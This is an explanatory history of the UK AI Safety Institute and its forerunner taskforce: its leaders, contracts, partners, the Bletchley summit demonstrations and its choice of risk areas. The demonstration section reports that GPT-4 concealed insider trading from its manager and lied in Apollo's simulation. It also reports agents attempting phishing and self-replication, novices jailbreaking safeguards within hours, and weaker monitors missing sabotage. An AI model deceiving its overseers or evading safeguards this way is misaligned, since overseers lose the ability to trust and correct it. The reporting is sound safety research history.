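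Irving explains his decision in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought AI was advancing faster than the methods for making it safe. Every existing approach still had to pass important theoretical or experimental milestones before anyone could rely on it. Researchers had known about many of the problems for years, and solving them would take time. He thought most people at AI companies meant well, but market forces pushed them to put speed ahead of caution, so governments needed to help them coordinate.

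He also expected to have more influence at the Institute than on a company's safety team, because few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. He discussed the choice with many people, and all but one thought the Institute was the better option.

Irving moved partly because he was uncomfortable doing safety work inside an AI company, since such work can also speed up AI development. He believed the benefits often outweighed this drawback, but relying on that argument day to day made him uneasy. He was relieved to move to work he was confident was good overall.

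Irving's job was loosely defined. When he was deciding whether to join, he asked what he would do if other people were already handling evaluations. Someone asked what he thought, and he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. In his first days at the Institute, the government asked him to check the technical details of the safety commitments that AI companies were to make at the Seoul summit in May 2024. He then spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The balance gradually reversed, until he was spending 80% of his time on broad advice, mostly to the Institute's research teams.

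Irving had become chief scientist by January 2025, when TIME quoted him under that title. In 2026 he announced that he was leaving for family reasons. He planned to return to the San Francisco Bay Area, start a non-profit for alignment research and continue to advise the Institute.

### Directors, managers and team leads

Research directors guided the science, while team leads built and managed the teams. In January 2024 adverts carried by WiredGov, the Institute asked each new lead to "build and lead a team". The cyber misuse lead would test models with techniques such as cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks, and study whether AI made novices more capable. An advert on IT Jobs Watch describes the chemical and biological lead as overseeing the team's technical plan and line-managing a new research scientist.

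The clearest evidence of the division between team leads and research directors is a 2025 AI Safety Institute advert for a job on a later team, which studied how to control AI systems. The new researcher would report to the team lead, Alan Cooney, and be mentored by research directors, including Irving and Gal. Summerfield was an exception, because Hogarth hired him as a research director specifically to lead one area.

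Leung's role as chief technology officer fell between those of the directors and the team leads. Hogarth counted her as part of the research leadership alongside the three directors, but her work was closer to running the testing programme than to advising on it. According to Perrigo, she was responsible for hiring staff and for designing and overseeing tests of whether models could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. Two separate teams covered those subjects, so someone had to coordinate them. The directors probably advised on research questions and methods, the team leads built the tests, and Leung ensured that the Institute could carry them out when a company offered it a model. This is an inference, because Hogarth did not explain in the progress reports who answered to whom.

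Civil servants also had authority over the research. Nate Burnikell worked on the UK's COVID-19 response and its scheme for housing displaced Ukrainians before becoming head of safety at the Foundation Model Taskforce. He was later deputy director of the Institute's research unit. According to the government's biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he "set research strategy" in that job and led the technical research and evaluation teams, which sounds much like the work of a research director or chief technology officer. The biography gives no dates for his time as deputy director, so it is unclear whether he was already managing the first five teams in 2024.

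Gal and Summerfield combined the role of research director with university jobs, but the Institute's later job listing, *Research Director*, describes the post as permanent and full time. By late 2026 Summerfield's fellow research director was Pawan Mudigonda, a former Google DeepMind scientist who had worked on AlphaEvolve, an AI system for discovering algorithms.

### The team leads who can be named

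Xander Davies is the best-documented lead from the original five areas. *Xander Davies*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as safeguards team lead and head of the red teaming group, which attacks the protections on frontier models. Davies studied computer science at Harvard, where he founded a student AI safety group. He is also a doctoral student at Oxford under Gal, one of the Institute's research directors.

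The New York Times reported that Davies was 25 in May 2026 and had chosen the Institute over a technology job in San Francisco. He would have been 22 or 23 in early 2024, when the Institute was looking for its first safeguards lead, so someone else may have got that job. The AI Safety Institute's mid-2024 advert, *Research Scientist / Research Engineer*, described a safeguards team with two sub-teams, one for emerging threats and one for evaluations and red teaming, under an unnamed workstream lead. Davies may have started in the second sub-team and taken over the whole team later.

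The first leads of the chemical and biological, cyber misuse and autonomous systems teams cannot be identified from the Institute's 2024 progress reports or job adverts, and TIME and The New York Times did not name them in their features on the Institute. It is therefore unclear which companies or universities they came from. The cyber and safeguards posts were still vacant on 5 February 2024. Author lists on the Institute's papers would be weak evidence of who led the teams, because they show only who contributed to a study.

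Summerfield led the work on societal impacts, but someone else may have managed that team day to day. According to the summer 2024 advert for research scientists, which covered all five teams, new hires would work closely with "the Workstream Lead". It is unclear from the advert whether Summerfield held that role for societal impacts.

### What happened to the work on social harms

When Chowdhury left, the Taskforce lost the person it had hired to develop its work on social harms. Hogarth presented the agreement to collaborate in other ways as part of an effort after the summit to focus on "a core research and engineering roadmap". He wrote that her other projects were part of the reason, but did not give the rest. His appears to be the only public account of her departure.

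In the February report, Hogarth also announced Summerfield's appointment and named societal impacts as an area for testing. This is evidence that the Institute was not dropping social harms in favour of weapons and cyber-attacks. A broad view of safety also had some support inside the government. After the summit, Clifford, the vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, told a House of Commons committee that unacceptable bias in an AI system was a safety risk, according to UK Parliament's record of the hearing.

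The change of leader may still have affected what the team studied. Chowdhury had worked on holding technology companies to account and letting the public probe their models, while Summerfield ran experiments on how people think. In February 2024 the Institute planned to study how interacting with AI affects people and what tasks they use it for, which suited his background. By the summer the subject had widened to include trust in information, psychological wellbeing and "unequal outcomes".

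The Institute's first test results, released in May 2024, covered the other four areas but not societal impacts. In November, however, Ilott and Leung listed effects on society among the subjects the Institute had built sets of tests for.

The research narrowed more clearly later. In *Research Engineer*, an undated advert for the societal impacts team, the Institute gave criminal use of AI, trust in information, psychological harm and malicious social engineering as examples of the risks it studied, but not unequal outcomes. The emphasis on crime matches the security focus that came with the new name in February 2025, when Kyle (2025) gave fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of such crimes in a letter to a parliamentary committee chair. The advert therefore probably dates from around then or later. Kyle had also ruled out a focus on bias. He did so a year after Chowdhury left and under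 a different government, so his decision explains the loss of that subject better than her departure does.

Research on how AI influences people continued under Summerfield. In 2025 the Institute published a study which found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. In 2026 The New York Times listed the manipulation of human behaviour among the Institute's main concerns.

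## What did the researchers do before there were teams?

Between July and November 2023 the Taskforce had a few researchers, no subject teams and one deadline, the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. It met that deadline with help from companies on short contracts and from non-profits that already studied the risks the government wanted to show. By the end of October it had 11 partner organisations, and most of their subjects later got their own research teams.

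### The first contracts

Work on cybersecurity began first. On 24 July, more than six weeks before the Taskforce named any partners, DSIT hired Trail of Bits, an American security firm, to develop tests of models' cyber abilities. According to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's public register of contracts, the job lasted four weeks and was worth £164,700. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, ran the work at Trail of Bits.

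Trail of Bits got two more contracts in September. Contracts Finder lists the first at £88,000 for two weeks. The second was worth £406,100 and ended on 30 October, two days before the summit. Its award notice, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)'s *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), still describes the work as developing cyber tests. DSIT awarded this contract without competition, saying that only Trail of Bits could supply the service "owing to technical reasons", which the department did not explain. The firm had already spent six weeks on the tests by then, and a new supplier would have had to start again with about six weeks left.

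DSIT also made direct awards to three other companies. The largest single contract went to Faculty, an applied AI company in which Hogarth had held a stake that he agreed to sell. Contracts Finder gives the contract's value as £487,325 and its end date as 3 November, the day after the summit, and the entry links to the summit's web page. Contracts Finder also lists £122,870 for Advai, a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, and £52,776 for life sciences work by Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy with experience in biodefence. Both of these contracts ran until 20 November.

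The six contracts came to about £1.3 million. Half went to Trail of Bits and 4% to Gryphon Scientific. The Taskforce's own researchers also worked on biology, so Gryphon's small share does not mean the Taskforce thought the subject mattered less. Hogarth did not say whether the Taskforce paid its non-profit partners.

### Eleven partners

Hogarth named six partners on 7 September and two more on 30 October. The government announced the other three in between, which IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023) reported on 20 October. The announcement dates do not reliably show when work started. Faculty's contract began two days before the first list of partners, which did not include Faculty.

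The matches in the last column of this table are inferences from each partner's subject.

| Partner | Announced | Stated work for the Taskforce | Closest later team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | 7 September | Cybersecurity risks | Cyber misuse |
| ARC Evals (now METR) | 7 September | Risks just beyond the frontier | Autonomous systems |
| Redwood Research | 7 September | Same agenda as ARC Evals | Autonomous systems |
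| RAND | 7 September | Same agenda as ARC Evals | Chemical and biological risks |
| Collective Intelligence Project | 7 September | Tests of social effects | Societal impacts |
| Center for AI Safety | 7 September | Links with other scientists | None |
| Advai | October | Vulnerabilities of frontier models | Safeguards |
| Faculty | October | Models' help to novice attackers | Safeguards |
| Gryphon Scientific | October | Models as a tool in the life sciences | Chemical and biological risks |
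| Apollo Research | 30 October | Loss of human control | Autonomous systems |
| OpenMined | 30 October | Infrastructure for shared research | None |

RAND, an American research organisation, is the least certain match. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's September report, Hogarth listed RAND researchers Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton alongside ARC Evals and did not mention biology. The case for biology rests on Mouton's publications at the time. *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), a RAND newsletter from two weeks before the summit, described a preliminary study in which experts played malicious actors and questioned models in fictional scenarios. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2023) found that models could produce worrying text, but left open whether it would help in a real attack. It is unclear whether this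 study was part of RAND's work for the Taskforce.

Gryphon Scientific's task was to identify the potential of language models "to drive rapid progress in the life sciences". This sounded more like an opportunity than a risk, but Gryphon's background in biodefence suggests that the Taskforce was also interested in how the same progress could help an attacker. None of the 11 partners had a stated remit in chemistry, although the later team covered chemical as well as biological risks.

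Accounts of Faculty's role also differ. According to the government's October announcement, reprinted by Dean (2023) in *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks*, Faculty would study how far language models could help a novice "bad actor" and how future systems might increase that risk. When the Institute described the work in February 2024, it named Faculty only in connection with safeguards. Faculty may well have done both, because how much a model helps a novice depends partly on how well its safeguards work.

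Several partners already had ties to the Taskforce. Paul Christiano, who sat on its advisory board, had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the "ARC" in ARC Evals. Some of the Taskforce's first researchers had worked at Redwood Research or the Center for AI Safety. Like the early recruitment by personal recommendation, these ties favoured a small circle, in this case people who already took catastrophic AI risk seriously.

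### The Bletchley demonstrations

On the first day of the summit, Frontier AI Taskforce researchers gave ten-minute demonstrations in four areas: misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Two days earlier, in the Taskforce's October report, Hogarth had predicted that the demonstrations would be the "most compelling and nuanced" presentations of frontier AI risks by any government so far.

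In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute described the demonstrations more modestly, writing that their purpose was "not to present robust evaluations research" but to show a broad audience the state of the field and hint at what the next generation of models might do. The material came from partners' independent research, joint projects and work inside government. The Institute summarised the demonstrations on societal harm and loss of control, but described its misuse findings as research done before the summit, so it is uncertain how many of these the audience saw.

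#### Misuse

Trail of Bits' experts divided a cyber-attack into stages and then into separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or getting stolen data out of a network. They scored language models on each task by comparing them with experts. The Institute concluded that models then in use might make a novice faster or more capable at a limited number of tasks.

That conclusion was weaker than it sounds, because the scores depended on the experts' judgement and the study had no comparison group of people attempting the tasks without a model. The study could therefore show roughly how good a model was at a task, but not how much it would help a novice. The Institute's example of the finding was a model inventing a convincing social media persona for a simulated network, which has little to do with hacking. The Institute thought someone could produce thousands of such personas with little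 time or effort.

The researchers also compared language models with web search. The two often gave users about the same information, though the models were sometimes faster. In some cases a model had an advantage because it could coach users and help them fix mistakes. But models were frequently wrong, which could leave a novice worse off. The Institute did not report how many cases it compared.

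With Faculty, the Taskforce also found that people with fairly little skill could get past models' safeguards within hours.

As part of the misuse research, government researchers tested a set of language models on 101 microbiology questions. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. With 101 questions, chance alone could shift a score of 60% by about ten percentage points either way, far too little to explain the rise.

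It is less clear what the models had learned. Guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options would score about 25%, so either the questions needed written answers or the oldest models often failed to give a usable answer. In the second case, part of the improvement would come from models following instructions better rather than knowing more microbiology. The Institute did not publish the questions or name the models. Answering questions correctly is also different from being able to do the laboratory work.

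#### Societal harm

The demonstration on societal harm was about bias. The researchers first repeated a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, which had found that image generators reproduce stereotypes. They gave the same prompts to a newer and wider range of models and took the first 12 images from each. The pictures were better than before, but the stereotypes remained. In some cases, a request for "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

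For the second test, which was new, the researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations, which stood in for social class. The model played the teenager's friend, as some apps do, and recommended a career. The researchers chose careers because different advice could lead to unequal earnings, a more concrete harm than most tests of bias had measured.

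The Institute gave results for one teenager, who liked French and history:

| Parents | Diplomat | Historian |
|---|---|---|
| Affluent | 93% | 4% |
| Less affluent | 13% | 74% |

A gap of 80 percentage points is hard to explain by chance unless the researchers ran very few trials. The Institute did not say how many trials it ran, which model it used or how large the gap was for other teenagers. It may have picked this profile because the contrast was so clear. It also reported that the advice was biased by sex, but gave no figures.

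It is unclear who designed the test. Siddarth and Huang, the two secondees from the Collective Intelligence Project, may have worked on it. Chowdhury's recruitment became public only two days before the summit, so she probably had little to do with it. The Institute was already turning towards effects on people's psychology and beliefs by February 2024, a year before Kyle ruled out a focus on bias, and it planned to study those effects with human participants.

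#### Loss of human control

The first demonstration of an AI agent used work by METR, formerly ARC Evals. METR was studying whether an agent could survive and spread without human help by earning money, buying computing power, copying itself to new machines and changing its approach when a plan failed. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested four agents on 12 tasks that they thought were easier than surviving and spreading in this way.

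Each agent consisted of a language model, either GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and a program that let it act. The program gave the model a goal, and the model wrote its next step. The program carried out that step, returned the result and prompted the model for another. The agents succeeded in nine of 48 attempts and partly succeeded in three. All four agents could find a password in a set of files, but none completed any of the eight hardest tasks.

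One of those tasks was targeted phishing, a scam that tricks a particular person into revealing private information. The agent had to obtain the login details of a Harvard student who had volunteered for the test. The researchers planned to intercept any email it sent and play the student's part themselves. In the attempt Kinniment and colleagues describe in detail, a GPT-4 agent took more than 100 actions. It researched a different person with the same name, drafted an invitation to an invented university event, and made an unconvincing copy of the login page. It then got stuck trying to sign up for web hosting.

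The summit audience probably saw a different attempt, since the AI Safety Institute reported that the agent had researched the right student accurately and that some of the METR material was unpublished. The summit agent also failed, because it did not finish setting up an email account or a fake website.

The Institute emphasised how little human help the agent needed, but in METR's published attempt, human overseers overrode GPT-4 ten times when it refused to continue. METR did this deliberately to measure what the agent could do rather than what it was willing to do. Without those overrides, the agent would probably have stopped much earlier. Kinniment and colleagues also warned that their tests could not rule out much more capable agents in the next generation of models.

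The demonstration that received press attention was about deception. Apollo Research, a British organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, set up a text simulation in which GPT-4 managed investments for a fictional company. The model could trade shares, send emails and report to a manager. It had been told that insider trading was illegal. In messages, "employees" told it that the company was in financial trouble, and one passed on a secret tip about a coming merger.

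The model acted on the tip 70% of the time. When its manager asked whether it had used inside information, it frequently reasoned in a private notepad that it was better not to admit it, and then lied. Apollo Research argued in *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023) that AI systems that deceive the people overseeing them could lead to a loss of human control.

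Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, said in the BBC's *AI bot capable of insider trading and lying, say researchers* that the team had needed to search for a scenario that produced this behaviour, which he found "a little bit soothing". He did not think the model was plotting and called its behaviour "more of an accident". The 70% is therefore the rate in one scenario, which Apollo had looked for and built around pressure to cheat. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive a user without being told to, but, as the Institute acknowledged, it does not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

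The Taskforce and Redwood Research also showed that a weaker AI system missed deliberate flaws in a stronger system's work about half the time.

### From four subjects to five teams

By February 2024 the Institute had rearranged the summit's subjects into the five that its first teams worked on. It split misuse into two workstreams, one for chemical and biological capabilities and one for cyber-attacks. Societal harm became societal impacts, and loss of human control became autonomous systems. Safeguards, previously part of the misuse research, became a separate area.

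The Institute kept using contractors while it built those teams. Gryphon Scientific returned in January 2024 on a contract worth £392,487 after an extension (Contracts Finder, 2024), more than seven times the value of its first. Faculty's next contract, also from January, was worth £1,054,475, and its listed subjects included jailbreaks, biological data and targeted phishing (Contracts Finder, 2024). By February the Institute had 22 partners, twice as many as before the summit.

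Unpredictable progress was the only one of the four summit subjects that did not become a team. The Institute published no summary of that demonstration and did not explain why the subject was missing from its list of areas for testing. It may have been a poor fit for a team that tests models. Testers can check whether one model helps with a cyber-attack, but to see how fast AI is improving they have to compare many models over time. The microbiology study was a comparison of this kind, and each subject team could do the same in its own area.

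In a later report on trends in frontier AI, the AI Security Institute found that models had gone from completing apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to completing tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience in 2025. Their success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour had risen from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%.

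## Why did the Institute start with chemical-biological, cyber and autonomy risks?

The Institute started with these areas mainly because it thought they carried the most serious risks, and because a government could test for some of those risks in ways that companies and universities could not. Both reasons fit chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks well. The case for testing autonomous systems seemed weaker, because experts disagreed about whether AI could escape human control and the tests needed little secret knowledge. Results from 2025 and 2026 have strengthened that case.

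The Institute's reasons appear in remarks scattered across papers written over about a year. It did not rank the risks in its founding documents or explain why it had left some out.

### How the list took shape

In September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce started with two examples of how more capable AI could increase risk. Systems better at writing software could worsen cyber-attacks, and systems better at modelling biology could worsen biological threats. The Taskforce repeated both examples in October, and neither report mentioned chemistry. The September report mentioned loss of human control only in connection with the work of a partner, ARC Evals.

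Officials planning the Bletchley summit limited its scope in a similar way. According to the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the summit would concentrate on misuse, such as AI-assisted biological or cyber-attacks, and on loss of control. The government thought existing international bodies and national policies were better placed to deal with misinformation, bias and mass automation.

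*Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), the UK government's October discussion paper for the same summit, surveyed a wider range of risks. It sorted them into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Societal harms included bias, disruption to jobs and the spread of false information. Misuse covered cyber-attacks, disinformation and science that could help someone make weapons. The government stated that the paper did not represent its policy.

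In November 2023, DSIT set four priorities for the new AI Safety Institute's tests: dual-use capabilities (abilities that can serve good or harmful ends), societal impacts, system safety and security, and loss of control. DSIT expected the list to expand as the Institute grew, but by February 2024 the Institute had narrowed it.

The table shows the heading under which each subject appeared.

| Subject | October 2023 discussion paper | November 2023 policy paper | February 2024 evaluation paper | Outcome |
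|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Misuse | Dual-use capabilities | Misuse | Kept |
| Cyber-attacks | Misuse | Dual-use capabilities | Misuse | Kept |
| Disinformation | Misuse | Dual-use capabilities | Not listed | Dropped |
| Persuasion | Misuse; loss of control | Dual-use capabilities; societal impacts | Autonomous systems | Moved |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control | Autonomous systems | Renamed |
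| Protections on models | A problem common to all risks | System safety and security | Safeguards | Narrowed and renamed |
| Bias | Societal harms | Societal impacts | Not listed | Dropped |
| Effects on users | Societal harms | Societal impacts | Societal impacts | Kept |

The Institute narrowed its work on misuse more than any other area. In November, DSIT had wanted to know whether AI could help malicious people persuade others, run large disinformation campaigns or acquire weapons. In February, the Institute limited this work to chemical and biological capabilities and cyber-attacks.

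Persuasion became part of the work on autonomous systems. On 5 February Hogarth described that work as covering models' ability to deceive humans, and four days later the Institute's own description read "persuade or deceive humans". Persuasion had first been included as something a malicious person might use AI for, but was now something an AI system might do itself. Disinformation was no longer included, and the Institute did not explain why. It may have seemed a poor subject for tests before release, because the damage depends on how many people see a false message and believe it.

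The Institute also changed "loss of control" to "autonomous systems", even when summarising the October discussion paper, which had used the heading "Loss of control". The new name describes something researchers can test rather than an outcome people fear.

The description of safeguards work also narrowed. In November DSIT had included the security of model weights, which someone could steal and run without any protections. In February the Institute mentioned only how well a model's safety features resist attempts to bypass them.

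### Severity and plausibility

In February 2024 the Institute wrote that it had focused on risks that were "both significant and plausible", and on subjects where it had the skills in-house or could work with a partner that had them. The AI Safety Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gave a fuller explanation that October. The Institute said its general rule was to choose the risks with the greatest potential for harm, and that it had also favoured subjects where government had special expertise and where it would not duplicate others' work. This account came eight months after the choice, so some of it may be hindsight.

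The severity of the possible harm is a reason to start with all three areas. A successful biological attack could kill a great many people. Cyber-attacks already hit hospitals, banks and energy networks. According to the UK government's discussion paper, many experts thought a loss of control over advanced AI could be permanent and catastrophic.

Severity does not explain what the Institute left out. *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, a UK government assessment that drew on intelligence, came out alongside the discussion paper. It forecast that digital risks, including cyber-attacks, fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images, would be the most likely and have the highest impact up to 2025. It also forecast that the manipulation and deception of whole populations would become just as significant. Of all these risks, the Institute's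 first misuse work covered only cyber-attacks. This choice makes most sense if the Institute was judging risks by their worst case rather than by the harm they were likely to do in the next two years.

The evidence of plausibility was strongest for cyber-attacks. *Impact of AI on cyber threat*, published by the National Cyber Security Centre (part of GCHQ), judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. British intelligence analysts reserve that phrase for a probability of at least 95%. But the October assessment judged it "unlikely", meaning a probability of 25% to 35%, that generative AI would fully automate hacking by 2025.

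The evidence on chemical and biological weapons was mixed. The discussion paper acknowledged that experts disagreed about how much AI would add to the danger. Nobody yet knew whether models gave people more help than a web search, because existing studies had not compared the two. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. According to the intelligence assessment, these barriers would persist, although they were falling and AI could make them fall faster.

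Loss of control was considered the least plausible risk. The discussion paper called it "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and reported that many experts thought it very unlikely. The intelligence assessment did not include it among the six most significant kinds of risk that could materialise by 2025. This was partly because the assessment looked only about 18 months ahead, while people who worried about loss of control were mostly thinking about later systems.

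Ilott and Leung offered a different justification in November 2024. They argued that if people feared powerful models might resist human control, researchers should measure the risk. DSIT had taken a similar view when it founded the Institute "to minimise surprise" from sudden advances in AI. This is a good reason to test for a disputed danger, since the effort of testing is small compared with the harm it might help prevent, but it applies to almost any such danger and so cannot explain why the Institute chose this one.

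### Skills and secret knowledge

Autonomy benefited most from the requirement for in-house skills or a capable partner, because METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research had already worked on it. Disinformation had no comparable specialist among the Taskforce's first 11 partners, which may be another reason it dropped off the list.

However, this criterion is partly circular, since the unit had skills in these areas partly because it had sought them. The Taskforce chose its partners before the Institute published its reasons, and several partners already had ties to the unit. The criterion also does not explain why the Institute included chemistry, which none of the first partners had a stated remit to study.

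DSIT made its strongest claim for government testing in the founding paper, where it wrote that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security". It reasoned that the tests required access to very sensitive knowledge. The claim was wrong as a general statement, because DSIT was already paying Trail of Bits for cyber tests and Gryphon Scientific for life sciences work, and the AI companies ran their own tests.

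In October 2024, the Institute made the more modest claim that state testers had a unique ability to use national security information in their work. That information is useful for designing tests, because researchers first have to work out how help from a model could lead to a real attack. They need to know who might attempt it, which steps usually stop them, and whether a model could get them past those steps. The Institute calls this "risk modelling", and it often depends on sensitive information about attackers and their methods.

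The argument fits chemical and biological weapons best. Testers need to know how attackers fail to tell a harmless answer from one that would help an attacker, and the important details are dangerous to publish. The argument fits cyber-attacks fairly well. GCHQ watches hostile states and criminal groups, and its director sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. But cybersecurity firms also know a great deal about attacks, and many of the skills are public.

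Research on autonomy risks gains little from secret information. Researchers need engineers and computers, not intelligence reports, to test whether an agent can rent a server and copy itself onto it. METR, a non-profit, could publish its methods and results in 2023. A government may still be a good place to do this work, but for other reasons.

Secrecy also makes the Institute's work harder for outsiders to check, especially in the areas where the argument for government testing is strongest. The Institute keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results, and it withholds findings that are sensitive for national security or commercial reasons.

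### Independence and duplication

DSIT also wanted tests that were "independent of commercial pressures". This is a strong argument for having a public body test AI, but it applies to every kind of risk, including bias, so it is little help in deciding which subjects the Institute should have picked.

The argument for using outside testers, who have no product to protect, carries somewhat more weight for autonomy and safeguards. Many leading companies openly aimed to build agents more capable than people, so they had a commercial interest in finding those agents safe. They also had a reason to think well of their own safeguards.

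In February 2024 the Institute wrote that it had set its priorities after "engagement across industry and academia". It did not say whom it had consulted or what they had asked for, so there is no way to tell how much those companies influenced its choice of subjects. In October it listed the freedom to choose which risks to test as one benefit of an independent tester.

The Institute left out other risks partly to avoid duplicating other people's work. The government had already given that reason for keeping bias, misinformation and automation off the main agenda at Bletchley. But the Institute cannot have applied it strictly, because it chose autonomy even though ARC Evals had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for autonomous abilities before their release. Repeating such tests can be worthwhile if nobody outside the companies and their contractors has been able to check the results.

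By May 2024 the Institute had a further reason to study autonomy. In the Institute's fourth progress report, Hogarth wrote that it was particularly interested in whether agents could help someone plan cybercrime or a chemical or biological attack. Its teams were building tests in which an agent had to carry out some forms of cybercrime from start to finish. This work connected autonomy to cyber and chemical-biological risks, which had stronger justifications. The Institute had also become good at building agents, and Hogarth said that its own ranked among the top three on GAIA, a public test of general-purpose AI assistants.

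The work on autonomous systems covered only part of what people meant by loss of control. In the discussion paper, officials described two ways it could happen. People might hand more and more decisions to AI because it was cheap and effective, until they could no longer easily take them back. Or AI systems might work to reduce human control, which would require the ability and a tendency to try. The Institute's February plan dealt with abilities, such as copying itself, deceiving people and creating more capable models. To detect a gradual handover, researchers would have to follow how companies and public bodies used AI over several years, because testing a model in a laboratory could not reveal it.

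### Why the list included safeguards and societal impacts

The Institute needed to test safeguards to interpret its results on biology and cyber-attacks, because a model's dangerous ability matters less if people cannot use it. By November 2023, DSIT had concluded that existing safeguards could not stop determined people from misusing AI, and the Taskforce's work before the summit had supported this.

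Testing safeguards also let the Institute give companies findings they could act on. A developer can fix a particular weakness in its filters once a tester has shown how the attack works, whereas a model's knowledge of chemistry is hard to remove without making the model less useful. In October 2024, the Institute cited such fixes as an example of how outside testing could make systems safer.

The focus on societal impacts is harder to explain by the Institute's own criteria. Just before the summit, the government had said that other forums should handle bias and misinformation. Yet DSIT made societal impacts a priority in the founding paper, two days after updating the summit's introduction. The department expected existing harms to grow as more people and organisations used AI. Some of its planned tests would run after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people used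 the model.

The agreement with the companies at Bletchley was probably one reason the Institute did not limit its testing to weapons and uncontrolled AI agents. According to the AI Safety Institute, the companies had agreed to work with governments on testing in areas that included both national security and societal impacts. The summit's delegates also discussed wider effects on society at length, according to the chair's statement published by the UK government, although they considered misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

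The government did not have the special knowledge of this subject that it had of weapons. DSIT planned to build on the work of universities and independent research organisations. One it named was the Ada Lovelace Institute, which soon became a prominent critic of the AI Security Institute's approach.

### The objection from the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute studies how data and AI affect people and society. Its associate director, Andrew Strait, objected to the emphasis on frontier AI in July 2023, before the Taskforce adopted the term in its name. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Strait called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that left existing models out of governance and regulation. Other critics suspected that AI companies liked the term because it shifted attention from the products they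 were already selling to future models.

The Ada Lovelace Institute made a more detailed criticism in *Safety first?*, published on 17 May 2024. Drawing on interviews with dozens of people who worked on AI testing or on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals, it concluded that the government's approach was failing to give proper assurance that AI was safe.

Its central argument was that nobody can judge the safety of an AI model "in a vacuum". Regulators can assess a new drug because they know roughly who will take it and what for. A general-purpose model may end up in a search engine, a benefits office or a companion app, and each use creates different dangers. Testing GPT-4 therefore reveals little about the safety of an app built on it. Even a small change to a product can alter a model's behaviour or override its safeguards, so the version government researchers test may differ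 from the one the public uses.

The methods also suited some risks better than others. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought that red-teaming and standard question sets were particularly bad at finding harm to minority groups. Companies could train a model on the test questions, or choose tests that made it look good. Because testing was voluntary, the government could not demand access to a model or stop its release. The Ada Lovelace Institute, citing press reports, said that three of the four main developers had not given the government the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models.

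It wanted the Institute to work with the regulators of particular industries and test AI products where people used them, for example by studying Red Box, an AI tool the government was trying out on its own staff. It also wanted Parliament to give the Institute the power to obtain models and training data and to block dangerous releases. It warned that effective safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year.

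In July 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a full study, *Under the radar?*. Strait accepted that tests could provide useful insights, but told ITPro that policymakers "should be wary about basing policy decisions on them alone" (*AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*).

The argument about context is weaker for some of the Institute's subjects than for others. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon would probably question a model directly, so a laboratory test can come fairly close to the real danger. Context matters more for an agent, because its abilities depend on the tools and permissions people give it. It matters most for effects on society, where, for example, a chatbot's career advice may do little harm in an experiment but a lot if every school adopts it.

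The Institute came closest to replying to *Safety first?* three days later, in its fourth progress report. Hogarth agreed that many risks "won't be inherent to the model" and would come from how people deployed it, and he announced a programme to make society more resilient to them. That October the Institute offered outside researchers grants of up to £200,000 to study such risks, and in April 2025 it announced 20 recipients, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. The Institute accepted the point about context but dealt with much of it through separate research, while its teams went on testing models.

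In February 2024 the Institute had already disclaimed some of what the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted from it, writing that it was not a regulator, that it would never designate a system as safe, and that its tests were only "a secondary check". This answers the charge that its tests could not prove a product safe, but not the complaint that nobody else in government was doing that job either.

The two sides gave very different accounts of access in the same week. Hogarth reported "real engagement" from the leading companies and said that the Institute had tested one frontier model before its release, but did not name the model. Access had improved by November 2024, when Ilott and Leung wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with the Institute to test their most advanced models. They also said that the government planned to give the Institute a basis in law, which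 they called critical to its power and independence. This plan was close, at least in principle, to what the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked for.

The Ada Lovelace Institute was still making a related point in 2026, when it warned that the government might be introducing AI into public services faster than it could evaluate the technology (Horton, 2026, *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*).

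### What testing found in 2025 and 2026

Later results can show whether models developed the abilities the Institute worried about, but not whether it chose the best priorities, because most of those results come from the Institute itself and concern the subjects it decided to measure. Models have also improved at almost everything, so a rising score in one area does not prove that the area deserved priority.

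In December 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that the best models scored up to 60% higher than experts with PhDs on open-ended biology questions. The experts scored 38%, so the best models scored about 61%.

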